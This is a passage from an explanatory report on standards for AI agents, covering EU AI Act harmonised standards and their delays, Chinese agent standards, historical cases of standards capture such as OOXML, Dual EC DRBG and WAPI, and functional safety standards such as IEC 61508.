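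Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways an AI agent can change without anyone intervening. Choosing among documented tools is fine if the provider tested for it. Continued learning that alters the model after sale may be a substantial modification. The hardest case is gradual drift, in which an agent builds up memories or finds new ways to combine its tools, because the EU's guidance is about whether a software update changed the product, and drift involves no update. Nannini and colleagues propose saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the version the provider assessed, and reassessing it when the difference passes a set limit.

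They also argue that a provider who cannot trace such drift cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU. This strict reading would exclude many agents with long-term memory. Regulators haven't had to decide whether they agree, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

Most agents will never be high-risk, and European law has a larger gap for these. The Cyber Resilience Act covers ordinary software, including agents, but only its cybersecurity. The EU's general product safety law probably does not cover software sold on its own. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no European law requires a company to show in advance that an ordinary agent won't hurt people in normal use. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, is writing cybersecurity standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, but it left browsers with built-in AI agents out of its browser standard.

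### Three years of slipping deadlines

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| April 2025 | Original deadline for CEN and CENELEC |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure and aim for the end of 2026 |
| May 2026 | Risk management and cybersecurity drafts go out for comment |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286, and the EU postpones the high-risk rules |
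| October 2026 | EN 18286 gains legal effect |
| January 2027 | Planned publication of the cybersecurity standard |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The rules for listed uses were originally meant to apply from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers gave the late standards as one of the main reasons for the delay, along with delays in setting up national authorities. For example, the committee sent out the cybersecurity draft for comment in May 2026, about nine months after the August 2025 due date given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

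JTC 21's job was hard because product committees usually deal with physical injuries such as shocks and burns, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, which engineers have little experience writing tests for. The risk management draft alone attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of already active experts who would finish the six most delayed drafts. The technical boards also allowed publication straight after a successful vote at the comment stage, without the usual final vote, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. Because drafts are revised after the comments, members may get a standard with wording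 they never voted on. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus.

Another measure could slow work on agents in particular. In September 2025 the boards postponed all new JTC 21 projects that the Commission had not requested, until the relevant working group had dealt with the comments on its requested drafts. A proposal for a European standard on agents would have had to wait. DIN was taking comments on the risk management draft until 11 November 2026, so the pause probably still applied to that working group in December.

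According to Digital Policy Alert, the quality management standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October. Companies that follow it can therefore already be presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirement, which does not bind them until the end of 2027.

### Texts from ETSI and the international committee

ETSI also has a baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223, which grew out of a British government code of practice. Its principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. One of them requires least privilege, meaning that an AI system gets only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. The baseline is not part of JTC 21's programme, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A company that wants to use it alongside prEN 18282 has to work out where the two overlap.

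Europe can also adopt international standards. American, Chinese and European delegates work on the same texts in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. Europe is already adopting the logging standard. SC 42's amendment to its terminology standard may matter more, since its drafters expect to define an AI agent. Committees in Beijing, Washington and Brussels all lack an agreed definition, and each would find it easier to adopt an existing one than to agree on its own.

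SC 42's other work relevant to agents is weaker. ISO/IEC 27090, on the cybersecurity of AI, covers prompt injection and tool abuse, but only as guidance. SC 42's draft on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, assumes that one system shows its results to one reviewer. Its standard on impact assessment, ISO/IEC 42005, has no method for assessing an agent that hands work to several others, each affecting different people.

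Europe cannot always use the standards SC 42 produces. SC 42's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. According to Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act. Nannini and colleagues explain that the international standard addresses risks to the organisation, while the Act protects people outside it. JTC 21 therefore had to write its own standard, which took time.

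### Private texts with legal force

The European method has a constitutional problem that the American one mostly avoids. Private bodies write and sell the standards, but lawmakers gave those standards legal effect in advance. Harmonised standards are voluntary, which is the usual defence, but a company that chooses another route has to persuade the authorities on its own that it complies, and few small companies will try.

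In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so judges could interpret it. The case involved a standard for crushed stone, which a builder had used under a youth centre in Dublin. The floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make it swell. The ruling gave the Commission good reason to check draft standards more carefully, which takes longer, because it now answered for texts that it had not written.

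If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused because of copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that refusal and found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024). The ruling covered requests to the Commission, and standards bodies still sell their documents. DIN charges at least €173.40 for a copy of the risk management draft.

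The court cases did not make the drafting more open. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission told an organisation that had complained about the process that JTC 21 shares its minutes and list of participants among those taking part, and that data protection and copyright prevent wider publication of the minutes. Many of those participants come from companies. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to get the standards bodies to be more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

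JTC 21's draft leaves each provider to decide what level of risk is acceptable. This partly avoids the problem of a private committee acting much like a legislature by deciding how much risk to people's rights is tolerable, but it leaves that decision to the company selling the system.

The Commission can take the decision back under Article 41 of the Act, which lets it write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that doesn't meet the request or protect fundamental rights well enough. Companies that follow these specifications get the same presumption, and companies that don't must show that their own solution is equally good. A committee of national officials would vote on the text and the Commission would consult experts, but JTC 21 could not block it.

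This would bring Europe closer to the Chinese method. It could also produce requirements that a consensus committee would reject, such as a maximum success rate for prompt injection attacks. But the Commission would need enough engineers who understand agents, and the Ombudsman has asked whether it has the expertise even to review the standards. By the summer of 2026, the deadline was more than a year past, which gave the Commission grounds to start, but the EU gave companies and committees more time instead.

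## How do companies and governments capture a standards process?

A participant captures a standards process when it makes the process serve its own interest over the purpose of the standard. Committees in Beijing, Washington and Brussels all rely on people whose employers will have to follow the standard, so self-interest is always present. An engineer can argue for a method her company already uses without capturing the process, as long as the committee can compare it fairly with the alternatives. It becomes capture if the method wins because of who sat on the committee or wrote the draft, and the people the standard should protect lose out.

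Companies and governments have filled committees with allies, written the decisive text themselves, chosen friendlier forums, set requirements that only their own products met, and weakened standards until everyone already complied. Standards for AI agents are too new to provide much evidence, so most of it comes from office software, encryption, Wi-Fi and chemicals.

### Filling the committee

In 2006 Microsoft wanted ISO to approve Office Open XML (OOXML), the format in which Word, Excel and PowerPoint save files. Some governments had started to prefer open formats, and ISO had just approved a rival one, OpenDocument, which IBM supported. Approval of OOXML would make Microsoft Office easier to sell to those governments.

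Countries vote on ISO standards through their national standards bodies, and each body settles its position in a committee at home. The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007) reports that in Sweden, a group of Microsoft's business partners who had taken no part in the earlier discussions paid the admission fee and joined in time for the vote. The committee backed OOXML by 25 votes to 6, with three abstentions, although people had expected it to lose.

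Microsoft acknowledged in *Open XML*, a blog post on the Swedish vote, that an employee had emailed two partners asking them to join and mentioning marketing activities and extra support. The employee withdrew the email within hours. Microsoft added that IBM had been calling many of the same companies to ask them to join and vote no. Joining late was within the rules, as Microsoft pointed out, but the Swedish institute cancelled the result because one company had voted twice, and Sweden abstained.

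Other countries had similar disputes. In Switzerland, which voted in favour, many Microsoft partners joined the committee shortly before the decision, according to *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures* (2007) by EDRi, a European digital rights group.

The international ballot still failed in September 2007. EDRi's *OOXML* reports that only 53% of the participating members voted yes, short of the two thirds OOXML needed, and that 26% of all votes were against, just over the 25% limit. National bodies had submitted 3,500 comments, and their delegates had five days in Geneva the following February to deal with them. According to ISO (2008), the comments raised just over 1,000 separate issues, excluding duplicates. The delegates discussed the issues countries considered most important and settled the rest by voting. Countries then had 30 days to change their positions, and the standard passed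 with 75% of the participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed the approval of OOXML, partly over whether members had been given time to read the final revisions before voting on them. Mackie (2008) reports in *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals* that ISO and the IEC rejected all four appeals without explaining why. The ISO and IEC subcommittee on document formats had roughly doubled its membership during 2007, but many of the new countries lost interest after the OOXML vote. Ballots on unrelated standards then failed because too few members took part.

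#### Who sits on the European AI committee

Campaigners make a similar charge about JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors corporate lobbying, counted the committee's members by employer in *Bias baked in* (2025). The committee doesn't publish a membership list, so the researchers searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who said they were members or whom others had named as members.

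| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society groups | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory counts companies and consultancies together as a 55% majority. In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry was in the majority, called this "a functional feature" of technical standards, and said that the full list had more than 200 experts (*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). But in February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that, in a questionnaire the committee had sent its members in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half.

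Both counts could be right, because they depend on how consultants are classified. A consultant who ticks "independent" on the questionnaire is no longer counted with industry, and companies alone make up only 38% of the campaigners' sample. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, so an outsider can't tell which label is fairer. The Commission can't either, because the list it can see shows only which national body appointed each expert.

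Who does the work may matter more than how many people take part. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the drafts closely and at most five write them. A large company can also join the national committee of every country where it has an office. One expert described watching delegates from seven countries raise their hands to make nearly the same point, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, although delegation leaders have to present the position their national committee agreed.

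### Holding the pen

A participant who writes the text may not need many votes. The best-known example involves a government agency.

Encryption software needs random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. In 2006 NIST published four methods of generating them. One, Dual EC DRBG, came from the NSA and was about a thousand times slower than the others. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, whose values are printed in the standard. Multiplying a point by a secret number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and repeats two steps.

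1. It multiplies Q by *s*, takes the x-coordinate of the result, drops 16 bits and outputs the rest.
2. It multiplies P by *s*, and the x-coordinate of that result becomes the new secret.

Suppose whoever chose P and Q picked a private number *d* and set P = *d*Q. An eavesdropper who knows *d* and sees one output can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to recover the point *s*Q. Multiplying that by *d* gives *ds*Q, which equals *s*P, and the x-coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next secret. The eavesdropper can use a little more output to identify the right guess, then predict every later number. Someone who doesn't know *d* cannot tell from P and Q whether anyone else does.

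John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked in 2004 where Q had come from. One of the drafters replied by email that Q was in essence a public key for some random private key. He added that Q could have been generated more openly, but NSA had blocked the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained the possible back door at a cryptography conference. NIST still kept the method. The standard let software makers generate their own points, but the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, later found that any product seeking FIPS 140 validation had to use the published points.

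In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. According to one NSA memo, the agency had become "the sole editor" of the international version of the standard. Reuters then reported that NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had agreed to weaken anything, and NSA has never confirmed a back door. Within days of the first reports, NIST told people to stop using Dual EC, and it removed the algorithm from the standard in 2015.

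NIST also changed how it works. Outside reviewers recommended in 2014 that it hire more cryptographers, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST adopted a written process for its cryptographic standards, with principles such as openness and balance. That year it also opened a public competition to find encryption that quantum computers could not break. Academics and companies from many countries submitted designs and tried to break each other's. In 2022 researchers broke one of the remaining candidates in about an hour on an ordinary computer, before NIST had standardised it.

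### Choosing the forum

Microsoft first took its OOXML document format to Ecma International, an industry association with the right to send a finished text straight to an ISO and IEC ballot. Ecma published the format as its own standard and submitted it. ISO and IEC members then had five months to judge thousands of pages that others had written, instead of drafting a format together.

Companies working on AI can choose between JTC 21 and its international counterpart, SC 42. European standards bodies are supposed to prioritize international work if it meets European needs. Consumer groups that the EU pays to take part in JTC 21 have no automatic place on SC 42, and those that join both committees need twice the staff. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were very similar to ISO/IEC texts. Seven of those international texts had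 a listed editor, and six of the editors worked for companies.

SC 42 and JTC 21 clashed over ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that Europe eventually replaced with its own. A Microsoft employee had edited it at SC 42 and was also the editor for the same subject at JTC 21. One expert who sits on both committees said that big technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the international text. The expert also said that SC 42's definition of risk would have let a company weigh people's rights against its own profits. The members finally agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the law required. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay, but none offered proof.

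Committees can also slow down without anybody planning it. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied the IETF between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was becoming commercial. He measured the share of each working group that came from private companies, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He also compared the IETF's standards with informational documents, which go through the same publication process but carry no endorsement, so people have little reason to fight over them. Each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Company participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which works out to about eight more months for a typical standard.

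Drafts from academics and non-profits took three to six months longer than those from companies. Simcoe suggests that the academics and non-profits were less able or willing to make concessions. In his model, committees waste time when members gain privately from having their own technology chosen and cannot cheaply compensate the losers.

Most IETF members want a standard to exist, but a company that dislikes a proposed limit on its agents may prefer no standard at all, in which case it benefits as long as the argument continues.

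### Requirements that only one's own product meets

In May 2003 China issued a mandatory standard for Wi-Fi equipment that included WAPI, a security method developed in China. The standard addressed a real problem, since researchers had shown that Wi-Fi's existing security was easy to break. But the government kept WAPI's encryption algorithm secret and gave it to only about two dozen Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have had to get it from one of those companies, which could mean showing a competitor how their products worked. Intel said it would not be able to sell its Wi-Fi chips in China once the rule took effect in June 2004.

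When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it accepted the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Under the agreement, governments may set mandatory requirements for purposes that include national security, but the requirements must not restrict trade more than necessary or treat imports worse than domestic products. Governments must also base them on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. If a requirement departs from those standards and may significantly affect trade, the government must notify other members while it can still change the draft.

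China could have defended a new security method, because the existing one was weak. It would have had more trouble defending the secrecy and the short list of companies, since neither made the encryption stronger. No WTO panel ruled on the requirement. Three US cabinet members complained to China's leaders in March 2004, and the next month China agreed to suspend it indefinitely.

China then published the algorithm and took WAPI to ISO and the IEC. In 2006 the national bodies rejected it and approved a rival from the IEEE, the engineers' association behind Wi-Fi, while Chinese officials complained of unfair lobbying. But by 2010 Chinese regulators were approving mobile phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and Apple added it to the iPhone it sold in China.

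OOXML had a milder version of the same problem. Its original text included settings such as one for spacing text the way Word 95 did. The drafters could not fully describe Word 95's behaviour in the standard, so they advised other developers to imitate it, but only Microsoft had the source code. After the objections, the delegates moved many of these settings into a separate "transitional" version, which Microsoft Office kept using by default.

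### Weakening the text until everyone complies

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later, as public opinion of chemical companies kept falling, the American chemical industry's trade association created a code called Responsible Care. It required the association's roughly 180 members to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

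King and Lenox reported in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company chose its own targets and graded itself once a year, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled a single member for falling short.

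King and Lenox used companies' public reports of toxic releases to test whether the code worked. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each company with others in the same lines of business. The companies that joined were dirtier than average for their sectors, and between 1990 and 1996 they improved their relative performance more slowly than companies that stayed out. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the results don't show that joining made a company worse, but they found no sign that it helped. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have told the public that it was making progress.

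Responsible Care names its hazards well enough, but it fails the second of the five tests because it doesn't make clear what conditions a plant must meet to comply. China's November pact on agents and the draft European standard on risk management have the same gap.

Committees can weaken a standard by writing recommendations instead of requirements, as well as by leaving out numbers. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that lobbying by technology companies had often kept the AI texts from ISO and the IEC to recommendations, because requirements are expensive. Sebastian Hallensleben, as chair of JTC 21, said on the record that many participants prefer "best practice" to enforceable requirements.

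After the study appeared, the chemical industry's association strengthened its code by adding outside verification and a way to discipline members, King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He and Lenox had found both missing. His later research suggests that after these changes, members became more likely to have management systems that cut toxic waste, though he was partly assessing the results of his own advice.

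### What to look for in China's agent standards

The state-owned operator China Mobile is drafting the mandatory agent standard with two state institutes. *People's Posts and Telecommunications News* credits it with long experience in networks, computing and AI, and with earlier research in three Chinese standards organisations and the ITU. Few organisations in China have probably prepared so thoroughly, and other companies will be responding to a framework that China Mobile has already tried out in several forums.

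China Mobile sells network connections, computing power and AI services. A rule requiring agents to verify users by phone number, for example, might have a good security reason and also bring the company business. There is no evidence yet that the text favours China Mobile. When a draft appears, foreign companies and smaller Chinese ones will be able to check whether more than one kind of product can meet each requirement.

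Companies can choose between forums inside China too, because ministries have their own committees. The CAC works mainly through TC260, while the industry ministry has its own AI committee, and both have produced documents on how agents connect. A company that dislikes one draft can put its effort into the other. The rivalry is also useful, because a company that wins over one ministry still has to deal with the other. However, the industry ministry's own institute, CESI, is also TC260's secretariat, so the two forums are less independent than they look.

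Civil society has little room to take part. A member of a national committee needs an employer's backing, and China's best-known consumer association is state-backed. Anyone can comment on a draft, but no independent consumer group or trade union takes part in the drafting to ask whether a rule protects users or only the companies that wrote it.

The clearest overlap between a drafter's business and the text it drafted is in a voluntary June 2026 guide to the safety of AI assistants. Xinhuanet, Xinhua's website, led the work with CAICT and other organisations. The guide sorts assistants into five levels and includes sensible measures, such as limiting permissions and isolating risky operations from the rest of the system. Its assessors would check documents and run penetration tests, in which they try to break in.

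The guide also stresses that an assistant needs an authoritative knowledge base to prevent false or polluted content. Xinhuanet's report on the launch describes Xinhua's collection of news, policy texts and material on mainstream values as pure and trusted. The drafters recommend building agents with this kind of knowledge into the assistant's memory. Xinhuanet plans to promote the guide and help set up the system for evaluating products against it, while continuing to rely on Xinhua's language data. So the same group helps write the requirement, sells something that meets it, and will have a part in judging which products comply.

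False content is a real hazard, and the guide doesn't require Xinhua's material. It demands ideological review in government uses, but that isn't capture, at least in the sense used here, because protecting the political order is one of the declared purposes of Chinese AI standards. Xinhua's commercial advantage is a separate matter, but the guide has no legal force and will become a problem mainly if government buyers start asking for a level that is hard to reach without Xinhua's data.

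### Expertise, and a regulator who can refuse

Drafters with an interest often know the subject best, which is a good reason not to assume that every corporate editor is acting in bad faith. In the 1970s NSA advised IBM on DES, an earlier encryption standard, and critics suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in the cipher's tables of constants. Around 1990 academics discovered a powerful new attack on ciphers and found that the DES tables resisted it unusually well. NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which made DES easier to break, and for years outsiders could see this weakening but not the strength of the tables.

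A regulator can also overrule the companies. The Commission refused ISO/IEC 42001, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and sent back criticisms, some about how detailed the requirements were. National governments and the European Parliament can also object to a standard. The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry into the process in November 2026 and found no maladministration, partly because the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). In China, the CAC could order China Mobile to change a draft.

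King and Lenox point to the American nuclear industry, where a similar arrangement seems to have worked. After the Three Mile Island accident, the operators set up their own inspection body, INPO. It twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. Plant owners listened to INPO because they knew the regulator backed it.

This defence has two limits. First, a regulator can strike out a bad clause more easily than it can notice a missing one, and the European Commission says it may not interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the law. Second, governments themselves distorted the process with Dual EC and WAPI. Other governments stopped WAPI, but Dual EC was dropped only after classified documents leaked.

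### How the remedies would have fared

A balance rule that limits each interest group to one third of the members, like ANSI's rule for safety standards, might have stopped the Swedish vote, but Microsoft resellers could have registered as users instead of producers. Dual EC went through an ANSI-accredited committee on banking standards before NIST published it. Balance didn't stop it because hardly any of the members could have spotted the problem.

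Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules for JTC 21 like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair argument against banning members with conflicts of interest, but a weak one against disclosure, because making consultants name their clients would exclude nobody.

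**Paid seats for the public interest.** The EU gives about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in all its standards work, including AI. They have some influence, though no vote. The small-business group leads the working group on the risk management and quality management standards, and the consumer group has experts in every working group. A paid outsider on the Responsible Care committee could at least have asked how much waste the companies meant to cut. An outsider working on Dual EC would have needed to be a cryptographer. For AI agent standards, the money would do the most good if it paid for people who know how to break into agents.

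**Open drafts.** Publishing WAPI's algorithm from the start would have removed its worst problems. Outsiders explained the danger of Dual EC about a year after NIST published it, but NIST took another six years to act. Open drafts help people find faults, and someone must also be obliged to respond to them.

ETUC explains that anyone in a country whose standards body belongs to CEN or CENELEC can comment on JTC 21's drafts during the public enquiry, without being a member of that body. But the structure of the drafts is settled by then, as it was when delegates faced 3,500 comments on OOXML. CEN and CENELEC keep their earlier working documents private, and publishing them would require giving up some control over texts that their members sell.

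**Publishing votes and affiliations** is the easiest remedy, and it would help most against packed committees. Swedes could protest because they knew who had joined and how the vote had gone. JTC 21's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who the other participants are or whom they work for. If the committee published each delegate's employer, and each consultant's client, next to the positions they took, anyone could see when delegates from seven countries represented the same company.

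The European Ombudswoman noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court of Justice has not decided whether the public has a right to such information. Her November request for more openness does not bind the Commission.

To expose a case like Dual EC, a committee needs to publish who proposed each number and how they arrived at it. A published vote would not have exposed it, because NSA had chosen the two points long before anybody voted. Chinese drafters already have to write explanatory notes on the tests behind their requirements, so the notes for the mandatory agent standard could show where each pass mark came from.

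## Did functional safety standards make machines safer?

Functional safety standards have probably made machines safer, but nobody seems to have measured by how much, and some of the worst accidents happened at companies that had a suitable standard to follow. The best-known of these standards, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and software-based systems that protect people from injury. The IEC published its first parts in 1998, and engineers have since adapted it for refineries, railways, factory machines and cars.

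### From a hazard to a number

In a guide to the standard, IEC (2004) defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a sensor that cuts the power before a motor overheats provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't have to respond to anything.

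The guide works through the case of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift to clean the blade.

1. The engineers look for ways the machine could hurt someone. In one common method, called HAZOP, a team goes through the design part by part with guide words such as "none", "more of" and "other than", and asks what each deviation would cause. Here they find that a worker could lift the cover and touch a blade that is still turning.
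2. They define a safety function that prevents this. If the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second.
3. They assess the risk. The injury might be a bruise or an amputation, and workers might lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The more serious and frequent the danger, the more reliable the function has to be. In the guide's example it needs SIL 2, the second of four safety integrity levels.
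4. They design the system to reach that level, and somebody who did not design it assesses the result.

The levels limit how often a safety function may fail. They use two scales because some functions run continuously and others, such as an emergency valve in a chemical plant, may not be needed for years.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or constant use) | Chance of failing when needed (rare use) | Who should assess it, at a minimum |
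|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | A separate organisation |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | A separate department, or a separate organisation if the design is new or complex |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | An independent person, or a separate department if the design is new or complex |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | An independent person |

For a cover that workers lift every day, SIL 2 means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. The limit applies to the combined failure rate of all the parts the function needs. If the switch under the cover fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, the circuit 3 × 10⁻⁷ times and the brake 4 × 10⁻⁷ times, the total is 9 × 10⁻⁷, just inside SIL 2. If the brake were slightly worse, the engineers would have to find a better part or install a second brake.

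The cover requirement does very well on the five tests of a meaningful requirement. It specifies a hazard and a condition, and an outsider could check it with a ruler and a stopwatch. The failure rate is harder to check, but makers of switches and brakes can test large numbers of them until they wear out.

The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) explains that safety systems can fail in two ways. Random hardware failures happen as parts age, at rates that engineers can estimate. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, installation or maintenance, and recur whenever the same circumstances do. Software doesn't wear out, and its bugs are all systematic, so copying the program onto a second computer gives no protection against them.

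The drafters therefore listed techniques for avoiding mistakes in software. Electronic Specifier's *Certifying Industrial Systems Using IEC 61508* notes that the standard generally recommends each technique more strongly as the SIL rises. At higher SILs, for example, it "highly recommends" limiting recursion, in which a piece of code calls itself and can use up the computer's memory without warning. A developer can leave out a highly recommended technique but has to explain why.

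The same approach applies to the assessor's independence. The table follows IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a late draft of the standard's first part. A company that uses a less independent assessor is told to record its reasons. It may use its own staff where the table calls for a separate organisation, as long as those staff have separate management and resources.

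The first edition did not cover deliberate interference with a safety system. The second edition, from 2010, calls for engineers to consider foreseeable attacks but leaves most of the detail to security standards.

### Thirteen years to agree

The accidents and near-misses that led to IEC 61508 went back to the 1960s, when computers began to replace simple electrical controls in industry. *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world* (Easton, 2024), a presentation for the trade association of the standard's users, calls it the culmination of more than two decades of work. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published guidance on computer-based safety systems in 1987, and engineering associations followed.

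The IEC set up a task group in 1985 to consider an international functional safety standard. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale 1995) described a standard that was still in draft. China was among the countries joining the work on a version for process plants. Four parts of the standard came out in 1998 and the remaining three in 2000. The second edition (IEC 2010) took another decade. By comparison, China has given the drafters of its mandatory standard for AI agents 18 months.

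Committees in each industry then wrote their own versions. Europe's railway standards, EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129, came out between 1999 and 2003, IEC 61511 for process plants such as refineries in 2003, and IEC 62061 for machinery in 2005. ISO 26262 for cars followed in 2011. It rates each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and whether the driver could still avoid harm. Jama Software's *Functional Safety Made Simple* lists about twenty related standards, though some are older than IEC 61508. The original drafters did not have machine learning in mind.

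IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for process plants, shows how a voluntary standard can gain legal weight. According to ISA, the American society of automation engineers, the United States adopted it in 2004. OSHA, the American workplace regulator, has told companies in letters that it regards the standard as good engineering practice, so an inspector can ask why a chemical plant has not followed it.

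Aviation has a separate standard for software, DO-178C, written by a committee of manufacturers, airlines and regulators at RTCA, a private American association. The first version came out in 1982 and the current one in 2011. Software gets a level from A to E according to what would happen if it failed. At level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, developers must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with independent checking.

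One of these objectives requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a warning sounds when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, for example, it is not enough to test one case where both conditions are true and one where both are false. An outsider can check the records. The maker cannot sell the aircraft without approval from a regulator, which accepts DO-178C as a way to show that the software is fit to fly. DO-178C therefore does better than most standards on the fifth test, about consequences.

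### What testing can prove

An engineer might hope to replace the listed techniques with a long test run that counts the software's failures. To meet the minimum for SIL 3, the test would have to show that a safety function fails dangerously less than once in 10⁷ hours.

If failures happen at a constant average rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a function failing at exactly the limit would get through it only 5% of the time:

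e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a failure rate of λ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, the required test time T is about 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one unit. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours. If the engineers fix the fault, they have a new program and must start the test again.

A company with 1,000 identical machines could collect enough hours in under four years. An annex on statistical evidence in IEC (2000) lets engineers combine hours from different sites only if each site runs the same software version, uses it in a similar way and has an effective system for reporting failures. The annex is stricter than the calculation above because it uses the most demanding end of each band. At SIL 4 it requires 3 × 10⁹ hours at 95% confidence, or about 340,000 years on one unit.

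In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that such software needs. One of the two shortcuts they also rejected is to record how quickly failures become rarer as engineers remove bugs, then project the trend forward. They showed that this still needs far too much testing.

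The second shortcut is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, two that each fail once in 10⁴ hours would rarely fail together. But engineers would have to prove that independence, which takes as much testing as before. In a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independent programs would have.

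*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Suppose an engineer who knows nothing about the failure rate treats every value as equally likely, then sees T hours without a failure. Averaged over the possible rates, the chance of getting through another t hours is T/(T + t). After a year without a failure, the chance of a second such year is therefore only one half. Past success alone is rather weak evidence about a period much longer than the one observed. Littlewood and Strigini thought that engineers could sometimes build software to the required standard, but could much less often demonstrate that they had.

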